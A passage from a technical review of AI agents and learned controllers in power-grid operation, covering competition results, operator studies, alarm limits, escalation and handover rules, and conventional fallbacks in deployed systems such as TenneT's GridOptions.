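| It fails without a valid alarm | −200 |

The two best agents each kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 weeks. In the eight weeks each one failed, the winner gave a valid warning five times and the runner-up four times. Both were poor at locating the trouble. Only one of the nine valid warnings named the right area, whereas random guessing would get three right on average. This count assumes that the timing error is squared, because the timing formula printed in the paper does not reproduce the published scores and the squared version fits them exactly.

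The winner sent 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over the whole test, and gave useful warning of five failures. Some of the other alarms may have been reasonable, because the agent then solved the problem itself, but an operator would still have had to look into every alarm. In two of the failures, both agents' last alarms came at about the right moment by luck, because the agents had no attention left for later ones.

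The winner failed three times without timely warning, and each time its best-timed alarm came only 10 minutes before the end. Marot and colleagues found that such failures often followed the loss of an important high-voltage line. Because no agent can give 35 minutes' notice of a random line failure, it can only warn beforehand that the grid would not survive one.

Better agents can also be harder to monitor, so an owner who improves an AI system can't assume that its old alarms will still work. Marot and colleagues tested a simple rule that raised an alarm when one line was out and another was overloaded. The rule gave a valid warning in 14 of 24 month-long scenarios for an agent that did nothing, but in only 10 for an expert agent that took corrective action, partly because some alarms wasted attention on overloads that the agent went on to fix. Simulating the loss of further lines raised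 these figures to 21 and 13, respectively.

### Later competitions and agents

For the 2022 competition, the organisers updated the simulator and data to represent zero-carbon grids, which *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) describes as even harder to control. The 2023 competition used a larger grid and redefined an alert to mean that the agent might not cope if a line failed within the next hour. This is closer to N-1 security and more useful to an operator, who can redispatch before anything fails. Grid2Op, the simulator used in the competitions, scores alerts once per line attack and by default deducts a point if the agent raised an alert and then survived.

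Artelys won the 2023 competition because its agent did better on alerts, according to the company's own account, *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024). The agent scored 64.96 overall against the runner-up's 64.11. It was slightly behind on operating performance and well behind on avoiding cuts to renewable power, but 12 points ahead on alerts.

Artelys built its agent in tiers. The agent acts only when it detects or predicts an overload. It tries switching first and adds redispatch if switching is not enough. Once the risk of overload has passed, it returns lines and plants to their original settings. It simulates each action before taking it.

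Newer agents often wait for a trigger before acting. For example, the agent in *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) acts only when a hazard signal is on. This limits needless switching, but the agent does nothing about dangers the signal misses.

*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) reports that models trained to imitate a neural-network agent completed 59 of 100 three-week runs, while the agent itself completed 37. This supports Sha's case for simple controllers, because an owner has little reason to run a complex model if one that is easier to inspect does better. But 41 runs still ended early. High scores also sometimes coincided with brief overloads, so an escalation rule should monitor line loading directly, not the agent's score.

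Malik tested a safety check on a small grid after a forced line outage. Without the check, the agent lasted about 50 of 200 steps. With it, the agent lasted 158 steps, and the check rejected about 24 actions per run. An agent with a separate planning level lasted all 200 steps, and the check rejected only one of its actions every four runs. However, the check did not keep lines within their ratings when used with the first agent, whose peak loading averaged 114% of the limit. According to the paper's appendix, the check replaces a rejected action with no action, which can't relieve a line that is already overloaded.

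On a larger grid, all of Malik's agents lasted the full 200 steps, even those without the check, so the test was too easy to show whether the check helps. The paper is also an unfinished draft that still contains an instruction to replace its figures, so its results deserve less weight than the competition results.

### Language models that call a power-flow solver

Language models can state a line flow that no solver has calculated, and the wrong number looks just like a correct one. To prevent this, *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam et al., 2026) proposes that the language model interpret requests and choose which programs to run, while a trusted program does the calculations. The system may report a result only if it passes a separate check. If the result fails, the system retries a limited number of times or reports that it has no answer.

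Several systems already follow parts of this approach. GridMind connects language models to programs that optimise plant output and study contingencies, and X-GridAgent answers plain-language requests by calling power-system tools. Rojas and colleagues built GridDebugAgent to repair cases where an outage leaves the grid outside its limits. It repaired 17 of 39 cases and reduced total violations by 52.3%. Operators would still need another remedy for the remaining 22 cases. Rojas and colleagues compared their systems with language models working alone, so the result doesn't show whether an ordinary redispatch program would have repaired more.

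A solver detects impossible flows, overloaded lines and voltages outside their limits if the study represents the right grid, but it doesn't check whether the language model has interpreted the request correctly. Suppose an operator asks whether line C can be out of service tomorrow afternoon, and the model sets up the study with this morning's demand. The solver calculates a flow of 560 megawatts on a neighbouring line with a limit of 600, so the check passes. That result is correct for this morning's demand, but with tomorrow afternoon's demand the flow would be 620 megawatts, which would overload the line.

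The best protection is to show the operator the inputs the solver used. A conventional program can read the date, demand, outages and line limits from the study file and display them beside the result. The language model should not produce this display, because it could repeat its mistake in the summary. Another program could compare the outages with the control room's schedule.

Retries also make it more likely that a bad plan will pass the check. If the check wrongly passes 5% of bad plans and each attempt is independent, a system that produces only bad plans has a 23% chance of getting one through in five attempts. The escalation rule should therefore count rejected attempts as well as judge the final answer. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) add that errors can accumulate as an agent repeatedly observes, reasons and acts.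 They find that agents in power systems and other critical fields still lack adequate human oversight and make little use of monitoring during operation.

### Learned control in the last tier

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's HADREC project applied reinforcement learning to emergency control, including load shedding. In simulations on the 39-bus test grid, Qiuhua Huang and colleagues trained neural networks to select where to disconnect load based on voltages after a fault. Conventional relays disconnect preset blocks of load at preset voltages, which engineers choose based on a limited set of cases. A learned controller can respond to the actual fault, so it could disconnect fewer customers.

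Marot and colleagues, who include Huang, also describe machine learning as suitable for emergencies because it proposes decisions very quickly, and they cite the laboratory's work. A trained network needs only one short calculation, whereas an optimisation program has to solve a new problem during the emergency. But relays already act in a fraction of a second, so the main benefit of a learned controller over relays would be smaller cuts.

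In later work, the laboratory penalised unsafe voltages during training. These penalties make dangerous actions less likely, but Malik points out that a controller may still choose a heavily penalised action in conditions it wasn't trained on.

In *AI-Driven Stabilization in Power Grids through Controlling Line Admittances*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) train an AI controller to change how easily current flows through selected lines. It acts in the first seconds after a fault and doesn't disconnect anyone. In simulations of 105 line faults on a simplified model of the British grid, the controller reduced frequency fluctuations over the following 10 seconds by about 53% on average. This measure subtracts the grid's average frequency, so it captures generators swinging against one another but not the whole grid slowing down. The researchers compared the controller only with no control,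 not with a conventional controller. The method might make load shedding less likely after a line fault, but the results don't show that it could replace load shedding when generation is short.

The case for using a learned controller as the last tier is strongest where growing demand has made fixed relay settings outdated. However, no further tier can correct its mistakes. If it also shares measurements with the AI that advises operators, one bad input could cause the emergency and disable the response to it. A relay with its own sensor and a fixed setting avoids this problem.

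A rough calculation shows how reliable a learned controller would have to be. Suppose that in a typical emergency fixed relays disconnect 500 megawatts and a learned controller disconnects only 300, but a failed response blacks out 20,000. Keeping the extra 200 megawatts connected is worth the risk only if the learned controller fails in less than 1 more emergency per 100 than the relays do. Blackouts usually last longer than controlled cuts, so the real limit would be lower. Showing with 95% confidence that a controller fails less than 1% of the time would take about 300 emergencies in a row without a failure. No grid has that many, so the evidence would have to come from simulation.

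On this evidence, the last tier should stay simple and independent. A learned controller could act before that tier, which would consist of fixed relays with separate sensors. Like manual load shedding, the controller should avoid the circuits assigned to those relays. It also needs a fixed cap on how much load it may disconnect, because the relays can't undo an unnecessary cut.

### When one model trains, checks and grades

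Several of these experiments use one simulator for almost everything. Shamseldein used the same simulation software to generate the training data, supply the figures for both safety checks and run the tests. Malik used the same simulator to predict the next step for the safety check and then to evaluate the result. If the simulator has the wrong rating for a line, the AI learns the wrong limit, the check approves flows up to that limit, and the test records no violation, so the results look excellent even though the fallback never acts.

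In the 2023 competition, the score of Artelys' agent fell from 66.24 to 61.74, or about 7%, when the organisers moved it to a more realistic simulator that it had not seen. Retraining raised the score to 63.29. A real grid may differ from either simulator by more than the two simulators differ from each other, so the drop in a control room could be larger.

The experiments also cover only part of an emergency. Shamseldein's runs last 40 seconds, so they end long before a 15-minute line rating expires. The competitions advance in five-minute steps, so a frequency collapse could start and finish between two steps. In the 2021 competition, the opponent attacked only one line at a time, which is far milder than a storm. None of these tests follows an event from AI advice through redispatch to automatic load shedding, so they can't show whether the tiers work together.

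Owners can reduce the problem of a shared simulator by grading the AI on a different one, preferably built by another team with its own data. They can also introduce errors on purpose. For example, an engineer could set one line's rating 10% too high in the model that the AI and its checks use, then grade the run with the correct rating. If the fallback acts too late, the safety margin is too small for an error of that size.

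## Studies of operators supervising AI advice

The simulations above leave out the operator, although many escalation rules end by handing the decision to one. People who supervise automation may show automation bias, which means following wrong advice because the automation is usually right, or missing a problem because the automation didn't flag it. Almost no published experiments have measured this bias among working grid operators. The closest studies followed one engineer in 2022 and eight operators in 2025, and neither was designed to test how people respond to wrong advice.

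### One engineer and a contingency tool

*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) presents an evaluation method and a pilot with only one participant, a research engineer with a doctorate who had worked for several utilities. The pilot took place in a replica control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and tested ACAT, a neural network that lists actions to keep the grid within its limits after it loses a line or transformer. The participant solved seven scenarios on the 118-bus test grid, each with and without ACAT's advice, and never saw the same scenario twice in a day.

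| Scenario | Seconds to solve, without and with AI | Disruption score, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: high voltage in the north | 591 / 0 (solved from memory) | 2 / 1 |
| Easy: high voltage in the west | 462 / 103 | 77 / 296 |
| Easy: overloads after a line loss | 417 / 630 | 568 / 491 |
| Medium: overload after a transformer loss | 468 / 918 | 369 / 182 |
| Medium: risk of voltage collapse after a line loss | 605 / 721 | 448 / 592 |
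| Medium: voltage collapse after a transformer loss | 289 / 148 | 203 / 370 |
| Hard: possible blackout, with no contingency results | 560 / 746 | 565 / 876 |

The disruption score adds up the changes the engineer made to the grid, so lower is better. He averaged 544 seconds with the AI and 467 without it, excluding the scenario he solved from memory. The difference could easily be due to chance. In the scenario with an overload after a transformer loss, he took over 15 minutes with the AI, about twice as long as without it, even though he had already solved it once. His solution with the AI disturbed the grid half as much, but practice may explain that.

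ACAT recommended load shedding too often and never suggested switching lines or starting idle plants. The engineer did not follow the advice to shed load in any scenario, which is the opposite of automation bias. He distrusted the tool, and in five scenarios his average trust ratings were 1.7 to 2.3 out of 5 for ACAT and 3.0 to 3.3 for the operating procedures. We can infer little from his scepticism about how an operator would treat a tool that had been right for six months. Short trials can't show how trust changes over that time, and *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) addresses how to design experiments that could.

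An engineer may also be a poor stand-in for an operator. In *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies*, Anderson, Kincic and colleagues (2024) write that US operators usually come from field crews or military power plants, and that they rely on experience, procedures and conversation, while engineers prefer precise numerical results.

In the voltage-collapse scenario, the engineer used the AI and found a complete solution on the study console. He then left out one step on the simulated live console, confident that the rest would be enough, and violations remained. A monitor that covers only the AI would miss this mistake by the engineer, so the security check should also cover what the operator is about to carry out.

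The engineer's heart-rate variability, which tends to fall under mental strain, suggested a higher workload with the AI in three scenarios and a lower workload in one, but he rated his workload nearly the same with and without it. He did say that interpreting the advice took longer than solving the problem without it, partly because ACAT identified substations by number and operators know them by name. A companion paper, *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), reports that he often disregarded the advice, which helps explain why it changed his performance so little.

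### TenneT's operators and the AI4REALNET project

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of all eight senior operators who used GridOptions at TenneT, the grid operator for the Netherlands and much of Germany. GridOptions suggests ways to prevent overloads up to 24 hours ahead. It gives evidence for and against several options, partly to discourage operators from accepting a single answer without thinking.

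Each operator did 11 small tasks in the control room, and nobody failed one. Four operators needed no help, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. Trust in AI tools averaged 69 out of 100. Only three operators rated their workload, and two of them were chosen because they had done very well in the first session. All three rated it at zero, which is plausible for planning a day ahead but is weak evidence about workload in a 15-minute emergency.

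All the options in the test were good, and Viebahn and colleagues suggest including poor ones in future tests. They also noticed that operators sometimes skipped the final look at the substation drawing because they already knew the switching steps. Skipping it saves time but could let a wrong step go unnoticed.

The TenneT study is part of AI4REALNET, an EU project on AI for electricity grids, railways and air traffic. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, which summarizes the project's progress to September 2025, describes 62 performance indicators, 12 test scenarios, protocols for measuring workload and trust, and software that imitates cyberattacks and failures. It reports no results from operators, but these may still come, since the AI-on-Demand Platform lists the project as running until March 2027. Project slides (AI4REALNET, 2026) list an alarm function in the grid assistant.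 An experiment that made the assistant fail with and without that alarm would provide much of the data needed to design an escalation rule.

Grid researchers could borrow test methods from railway and air traffic research. Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026) draws on simulations of automatic train operation with several human roles at once. The American engineer, by contrast, filled three control-room roles alone, so he had no colleague to catch his mistake and no phone calls to interrupt him. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) assesses AI agents on the certified simulator course that trainee controllers take, with expert instructors helping to mark them. This tests the AI rather than its supervisor, but instructors could use the same course to see whether a controller notices an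 agent's errors.

### How many alarms an operator can handle

ISA-18.2, the American alarm-management standard for process plants, reserves the term "alarm" for abnormal conditions that require a timely response from the operator. Other information belongs in a log or on a status display. Designers set an alarm's priority by how serious the consequences are and how little time there is to prevent them. A common target is about 80% low priority, 15% medium and 5% high, because high-priority alarms won't stand out if there are dozens of them a day.

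Persistence times and separate exit thresholds keep a measurement hovering around its limit from repeatedly setting off the same alarm. Operators can also shelve a nuisance alarm, which silences it for a fixed time. Software can suppress alarms that follow from a known state, such as a zero-flow alarm on a line that a crew has taken out for maintenance.

Under ISA-18.2, about 150 alarms a day per operator (6 an hour) is very likely acceptable, and about 300 a day (12 an hour) is the most one person can manage. EEMUA 191, an older British guide, has similar thresholds: one alarm every 10 minutes is acceptable and one every 5 is manageable. These figures are based mainly on surveys of process plants and on engineering judgement about how long a response takes. If each alarm takes four minutes, 6 an hour take up 24 minutes and 12 take up 48. Grid alarms may need more or less time, so control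 rooms should measure their own response times.

On an ordinary day, the AI monitor in the earlier calculation, which checks a recommendation every five minutes, raises about three alarms, or 2% of the 150. Twenty such monitors would raise 63. If a storm made 5% of recommendations faulty, the twenty would raise nearly 14 alarms an hour, more than the manageable maximum even before counting alarms from the grid itself.

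A shared fault could be worse still, because one wrong breaker position might set off all 20 monitors within five minutes, and more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes counts as an alarm flood. Software should combine these into a single alarm that identifies the suspect input. When an equally safe conventional forecast automatically replaces an AI forecast and the operator has nothing to do, no alarm is needed and a clear change on the status display is enough.

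### Manual skill and spare attention

NERC has called for the operator to have the final input. This depends on operators being able to judge the AI's advice, and they may lose that ability if they rarely solve problems themselves. NERC once suggested that less experienced staff could use AI to do a senior operator's work, but those staff would have the least skill to fall back on. Wenskovitch and colleagues, citing Onnasch and colleagues (2014), write that automation errors have the most severe consequences when the level of automation is highest.

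The opposing argument is that operators are already overloaded and good decision support would free their attention. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) argue that conventional supervision cannot keep up with the growing amount of information, uncertainty and coordination in a control room. Anderson and colleagues report that even a small or mid-sized grid operator collects thousands of measurements every few seconds. They add that an experienced control-room operator knows whether an action will raise or lower voltage but may find it very hard to estimate by how much when the grid is in an unusual state.

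This last point narrows the worry about lost skill. Operators have long relied on power-flow programs for those estimates, and they can still use the programs when they fall back from AI. The skills they need to preserve are recognising a problem, choosing a remedy and testing it with the conventional program.

The engineer's heart readings are weak evidence against the claim that AI frees attention, and the three TenneT ratings are weak evidence for it, because both datasets are small. Neither study compared operators' unaided performance before and after months of using AI, so neither could test for skill loss. Owners could collect this data by having operators solve simulator problems without AI before it is introduced and every few months afterwards.

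Some designs are also meant to keep people practising. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) includes a mode of support that requires the person to reflect or contribute. A day-ahead planning tool could have operators enter their own plan before seeing the AI's. During a 15-minute overload, this step would take too long.

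### What a handover message must contain

*Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) proposes a sequence for handling unplanned outages, based partly on two sessions in which TenneT operators thought aloud as they worked. The AI detects the outage and conveys how urgent it is. The operator looks at plans that software has already calculated, then requests a new calculation that covers one region and takes less than five minutes. Koster and colleagues have not tested this sequence in an experiment with operators. The new calculation could use nearly a third of a 15-minute limit, so the AI's alert should arrive with a usable plan attached.

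A handover message needs to tell the operator:

- which limit is at risk, the current reading and the deadline
- what the AI has already done, including any unfinished steps
- why the AI is out of use and which of its inputs are suspect
- which conventional plan is ready, and its expected effect in numbers
- when someone must confirm the plan, and what happens otherwise

Suppose line A in the earlier example trips at 14:00. At 14:01:20, after the security check rejects the AI's proposed switching, the message could read: "Line B at 1,120 MVA, limit 1,000, clear by 14:15. AI switching rejected: overloads line C. No AI action taken. Redispatch ready: 340 MW west to east, brings line B to 950. Confirm by 14:03 or supervisor takes over." The message uses the names that operators use and leaves out the AI's confidence score.

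### Takeover times and unanswered alarms

Neither the American study nor the Dutch one timed a takeover from a failing AI, but the engineer's results suggest that a rule should allow several minutes if the operator has to devise a solution. Without AI, he took between 289 and 605 seconds on his first attempts. Redispatch in the line B example needs about 6.5 minutes after the operator orders it, which leaves 510 of the 15 minutes' 900 seconds to decide what to order. The engineer would have been too late in three of his seven scenarios, even though he was rested and expecting a problem.

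Approving a prepared plan should be much faster. In the line B example, the operator confirms redispatch 10 seconds after the check rejects the AI's advice, but by then the plan has been ready for 70 seconds. Owners should measure this time in drills that include night shifts and phone calls, because operators coordinate most control actions by speaking to field crews and other control centres. If an owner times 59 realistic takeovers, it can be 95% confident that at least 95% of takeovers would take no longer than the slowest one.

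If nobody answers, the rule should first alert someone else. Only the action itself should count as an answer, because an operator may silence an alarm by reflex while dealing with another problem. For line B, the alarm could reach the shift supervisor at 14:02. At 14:03 the supervisor would take over, or the conventional program could send the redispatch if the owner had approved this in advance and capped its size. An unnecessary redispatch wastes fuel, but operators can reverse it.

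If the control room doesn't respond, authority should pass to another staffed centre that can monitor the line independently. Neither a lack of response nor missing data should automatically trigger load shedding. An owner who also wants protection in case the second centre doesn't respond could install equipment that sheds a fixed amount of load at the deadline, but only if two independent meters still show the overload. In North America, this would be a remedial action scheme, subject to the usual review.

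The operators may also be silent because the alarm never reached them. Before the 2003 North American blackout, for example, alarm software failed and the operators didn't know. A separate device should therefore send a test signal through the alarm system every minute and alert the control room by another route if the signal doesn't arrive.

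## Fallbacks in systems already in use

TenneT has deployed GridOptions, the planning tool from the 2025 operator study, in its control room. As a fallback, operators simply disregard the tool and plan as they did before. Leyli-abadi and colleagues call GridOptions the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room in one passage and "one of the first" in another, which is the safer claim. The term "AI" needs some care because the first version relies on optimisation, not machine learning. GridOptions is therefore better evidence about how operators and planning software divide the work than about how a learned model fails.

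### How GridOptions plans a day

*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes a first version of the tool that covers part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid, with nine controllable substations. Many solar parks want to connect there, and the power flows have become unfamiliar to operators. Every evening, operators check whether the grid will be secure the next day. The tool suggests other ways to connect lines inside substations, mostly by opening or closing the couplers between busbars, the heavy conductors to which lines attach. This redirects power at almost no cost.

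A plan specifies the layout for every time step of the day. The full method has six steps:

1. A fast approximate calculation finds the flows for every permitted layout and time step, both with everything in service and after each single outage.
2. A filter keeps layouts that stay within limits, and prefers those that operators could leave in place for many hours.
3. A shortest-path search links the layouts into plans for the day. Switching and heavily loaded lines both add to a plan's cost, and the program repeats the search with many different weightings of these costs.
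4. The program selects 20 to 30 plans that perform well and differ in the substations they use.
5. The commercial power-flow program that TenneT already uses in operations calculates the flows for these plans in full, including single outages.
6. The operator compares the plans on a dashboard and chooses one.

The fifth step, a security check, can catch errors that the approximation introduced in the first step. But both calculations use the same forecasts. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that day-ahead data usually contains errors, and suggest rechecking plans later against real-time data.

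In its first deployment, TenneT gave operators a fixed shortlist of plans instead of running all six steps every evening. The calculations took too long, and operators would have had to understand unfamiliar plans each day. Engineers run the first four steps offline on historical days, then update the shortlist perhaps once a month after going through the new plans with operators. Only the full power-flow check and the dashboard run daily.

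This arrangement would suit many AI advisers. People examine the plans when they have time, and software tests each plan against the next day's conditions. The arrangement's weakness is that the shortlist may contain no useful plan for an unusual combination of outages. The software would then show overloads under every plan, but operators would know the evening before and could arrange redispatch.

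### What happens if GridOptions fails

Viebahn and colleagues do not describe a procedure for when the tool fails. A crash is fairly harmless because operators carry out every action themselves and have hours to prepare. They can go back to their own plans or keep all the couplers closed, which they prefer when it causes no overload. If they miss a good switching plan, the likely result is extra redispatch.

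A wrong plan is more dangerous than no plan because the operator may act on it. The dashboard offers some protection by showing the loading after each outage, the altered switches and any equipment that operators cannot switch remotely. But the first version did not optimise for voltage or stability after a fault, so an operator who chose a plan on line loading alone would still have to check both.

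Operators would also have less time to replace a rejected plan if TenneT used the tool closer to real time, which Viebahn and colleagues list as a next step. An operator who rejects a plan at 8 p.m. can spend an hour making another for the next day, but an operator with ten minutes until an overload would need a conventional plan already prepared.

The main public result, from TenneT and its partners, is that fairly simple switching plans often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10–20% compared with no switching. If these percentages refer to the original loading, a line forecast at 110% of its limit would fall to between 88% and 99%. On one example day they give, switching two substations in the morning removed the overloads in all but one time step. The remaining overload would need another remedy, such as redispatch. Viebahn and colleagues also report an improvement over the plans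 operators often consider, but leave the analysis of a large set of congested days to another article. They don't report how often operators followed a plan or how often a chosen plan failed on the day.

Leyli-abadi and colleagues analyse GridOptions as an example of "AI-assisted full human control", in which software may suggest actions but people carry them all out. They also describe joint control, where people and software can both act, and full AI control, where operators direct automated functions. Under full AI control, they require the system to fall back to lower levels of automation after a fault and give operators detailed control.

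They would consider giving GridOptions more autonomy only after it has shown enough reliability, robustness and explainability, and they say that someone still has to quantify the first two. That is the right order, though they set no thresholds. They also suggest an alert when the tool recommends a remedial action it has not recommended before. This would be a simple way to trigger an extra check, because a program can compare the recommendation with the log without using the AI.

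### How far AI has reached into control rooms

Tools of this kind were still rare when NESO, Great Britain's system operator, reviewed software for optimising network layouts. It found promising trials, but the products were in test environments or gave control rooms limited support. A few transmission operators were in the early stages of using machine learning for the task.

NESO also found that approximate calculations were fast enough to check for line overloads, but full power-flow calculations were too slow for planning within the day. This affects the fallback as well as the tool, because if the full calculation can't finish in time, the operator has a recommendation without a complete security check. TenneT's shortlist reduces this problem by giving the full program only a few plans to test.

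An older, broader survey appears in *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, by a working group of CIGRE, the international association of grid engineers. The group surveyed 109 participants in 26 countries, including 58 system operators, between late 2022 and early 2023. It chose five uses to study in depth, based on their maturity and the industry's interest: renewable energy forecasts, stability assessment, alarm management and reporting, visual inspection, and congestion management. Only congestion management normally involves recommending changes to the running grid. The survey predates many current AI systems, so it is a poor guide to how common each use is now.

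ERCOT's 2025 white paper describes two machine-learning tools that ERCOT has built. One forecasts how much energy the grid's batteries hold. The other forecasts the consumption of large flexible loads, which are big customers that can change their demand quickly. Both tools update every hour and look ahead two hours in five-minute steps, and a day and a week in hourly steps. Staff use them to identify and analyse problems in the market. As ERCOT describes them, neither tool sends instructions to power plants.

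Each forecast averages the results of seven models, and a separate neural network provides another forecast for some extreme weather. Averaging smooths out small errors but doesn't remove large ones. Suppose six models estimate that the batteries hold 4,000 megawatt-hours and the seventh breaks and estimates 500. The average drops to 3,500, while the median stays at 4,000. Software could withdraw a model when its estimate is far from the others, but this check would not catch bad data that all seven share.

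ERCOT first presents a third tool, which detects anomalies in market prices, as already deployed, but later describes it as under development. It found that most price anomalies came from wrong inputs to its dispatch program, which sets the output of power plants. ERCOT is building the tool because its existing rule-based detection is slow and error-prone, and some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months. These weaknesses matter to anyone who plans to use conventional software as a fallback.

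A conventional dispatch program is the natural replacement for an AI that recommends redispatch. If the conventional program's inputs can be wrong for months, the absence of machine learning isn't enough to make it trustworthy. The escalation rule should require a check of the inputs the two programs share before the operator relies on the replacement.

ERCOT also expects that language models could recommend emergency actions, including load shedding. CISA and its partners advise against letting such models make safety decisions, and an operator with five minutes to act may have time to do little more than accept the recommendation. ERCOT has more basic problems to fix first, as it describes much of its data as incomplete, inconsistent or hard to access, and says that few of its staff are prepared to develop and use machine-learning software. A shortage of such staff would also prolong any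 fallback, because someone has to find out what went wrong with a model before it can be used again.

A more promising use on ERCOT's list is speeding up the calculation that optimises plant output within security limits. This calculation is so slow that ERCOT has to limit the scope of its real-time studies. A learned model could pick out the outages most likely to cause trouble, and the conventional program could then study those in full. If the model failed, operators would still have the narrower set of studies they use today.

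### Automatic control of local congestion

RTE, the French transmission operator, has developed adaptive zone controllers (NAZA, from their French initials) that act on local congestion without an operator approving each step. They can order wind and solar farms in a small area to reduce output when a line approaches its limit. They use model predictive control, which repeatedly optimises the next actions using a model of the local grid. Engineers can inspect the optimisation's objective and limits directly, although the model may still be wrong.

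Any controller of this type needs a fallback that works without waiting for an operator. If it loses contact with a wind farm, it can't confirm that the farm has followed its instruction, so it should act as if the farm hasn't and reduce output elsewhere. If the optimisation fails, the controller could order a reduction that engineers calculated in advance.

The controller may also lack the means to solve the problem. Suppose a line is overloaded by 40 megawatts and all the farms under the controller's command can relieve only 30. The controller should order the 30 and alert the operator immediately, because redispatch has to remove the remaining 10 before the line's emergency rating expires. Waiting to see the effect of the farms' reductions would leave the operator less time to act.

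### The record of fixed automatic schemes

Remedial action schemes have been in service for decades and are the closest conventional counterpart to an AI that acts by itself, so the share of their operations that were correct would be a useful benchmark. North American regions publish misoperation rates for protection relays, but these rates don't cover remedial action schemes. NERC's standard for investigating relay errors, *Protection System Misoperation Identification and Correction*, excludes the schemes, which have their own rules.

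According to ERCOT's *ROS Report* (2020), owners of remedial action schemes in Texas must document every misoperation and its correction, and send the record to ERCOT and two oversight bodies. Under the report's counting rules for relays, a communication failure counts as a misoperation only if it makes the relays operate wrongly. If the same rule were applied to a fallback whose communication link was down for three weeks, the count would show no error as long as nothing happened on the grid in that time. Owners should therefore record how long a fallback was unavailable, as well as how often it went wrong.

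Relay statistics still give a useful measure of how well fixed logic performs across a large region. WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) gives a misoperation rate of 4.55% for western North America, based on 214 misoperations, which implies about 4,700 operations. The rates since 2020 have all been between 4.55% and 5.17%. WECC describes a downward trend, but chance alone could produce differences of that size.

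WECC attributes 57% of these misoperations to human error and 32% to failed components. Incorrect settings alone caused 88, up from 55 the year before, an increase that is probably not due to chance. WECC suggests that unfamiliar settings on new digital relays and the loss of experienced staff may have contributed. Even a fallback with simple logic can fail if someone enters the wrong settings, so an owner who keeps fixed relays as the last tier should have a second engineer check every setting.

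The overall rate also combines errors with different consequences. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q1 2025* (2025) gives a quarterly rate of 4.7%, and all but one of the misoperations were unnecessary trips. The most serious western misoperation from 2020 to 2024, by NERC's impact score, was a slow trip during a fault at a 345-kilovolt transformer, caused by an incorrect setting. In a single percentage, that event would count the same as an unnecessary trip on a minor line.

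### How quickly to withdraw a faulty scheme

NERC and WECC's *NERC Petition for PRC-004-WECC-2 Retirement (RD18-3-000)* (2018) describes a former western rule for relays and remedial action schemes on certain major transmission paths. If one operated when it shouldn't have, the owner had to take it out of service within 22 hours of identifying the error. If one failed to operate when it should have, it could stay in service if the owner repaired or replaced it within 20 days.

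The rule dates to two disturbances in July 1996. Both began when the same 345-kilovolt line flashed over to a tree, and equipment on the same element misoperated twice within 24 hours. WECC concluded that promptly taking the equipment out of service would give operators time to fix the cause before the error happened again. Leaving a scheme in service after it fails to operate also makes some sense, since it may work next time and still provides some protection.

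Withdrawing a scheme forces operators to reduce the line flows that depended on it. NERC and WECC asked FERC to retire the rule because continent-wide standards already covered its purpose and were more flexible. They pointed out that operators must assess the state of the grid at least daily while a facility relies on a single scheme. The rule gave control-room staff 24 hours to look for apparent errors and protection engineers 20 business days to analyse every operation. The continent-wide standard for these schemes now gives owners 120 days to analyse an operation.

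The old deadlines suit AI advice better, because a conventional calculation can take over while engineers investigate. A model that gave a harmful recommendation should be taken out of use at once. One that gave no answer could remain available once it responds again, as long as the conventional program runs beside it and the owner sets a repair date.

### Data-centre cooling

Outside the grid, Google uses a learned system that controls data-centre cooling directly and has a conventional fallback. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind described the system in August 2018. Every five minutes, it took readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how possible actions would affect energy use. The system then chose the actions that would save the most energy within safety limits. An earlier version had only recommended actions, which operators carried out.

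The system discarded actions in which it had low confidence. The remaining actions had to satisfy limits set by the data-centre operators, and the local control system then checked them against its own limits before carrying them out. Google also kept the AI within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed. Operators could exit AI control at any time, and the site would return smoothly to its previous conventional rules. The design also included automatic failover.

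A grid operator could copy the separation between the cloud and the site. The local controller applies its own limits and can run the cooling by itself, so it can keep operating if the connection fails or the AI sends a bad command. A substation controller could likewise reject a remote AI's command that would overload local equipment. It could not detect that the same command would overload a line 100 kilometres away, so grids also need a check that covers the whole network.

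A data centre's cooling plant usually has some time before rising temperatures endanger the servers, whereas losing one power line immediately shifts flow to others. Google owns both the plant and the equipment it cools, so it can set the limits and order the return to conventional control itself. Grid operators often need action from power plants and neighbouring networks that they don't own. A storm can also leave a grid with a layout that no existing rules cover, so its operators may not be able to return to earlier rules as a data centre can.

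Google reported that energy savings grew from 12% at launch to about 30%. This shows that the AI could be useful within narrow limits, but not how well the fallback worked. To judge the fallback, an owner would need to know how often the local controller rejected commands, how often control returned to the conventional rules and whether temperatures stayed within limits during each transfer.

### What years without trouble can show

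TenneT, ERCOT and Google each chose which of their results to publish. A company that abandoned an AI tool because it gave bad advice would have less reason to write about it, so published cases probably make such tools look better than they are. WECC's relay figures are less prone to this bias because owners across the region have to report their misoperations. A similar requirement to report each time an AI component is withdrawn, including what triggered the withdrawal and how long the repair took, would produce better evidence than more accounts of successful projects.

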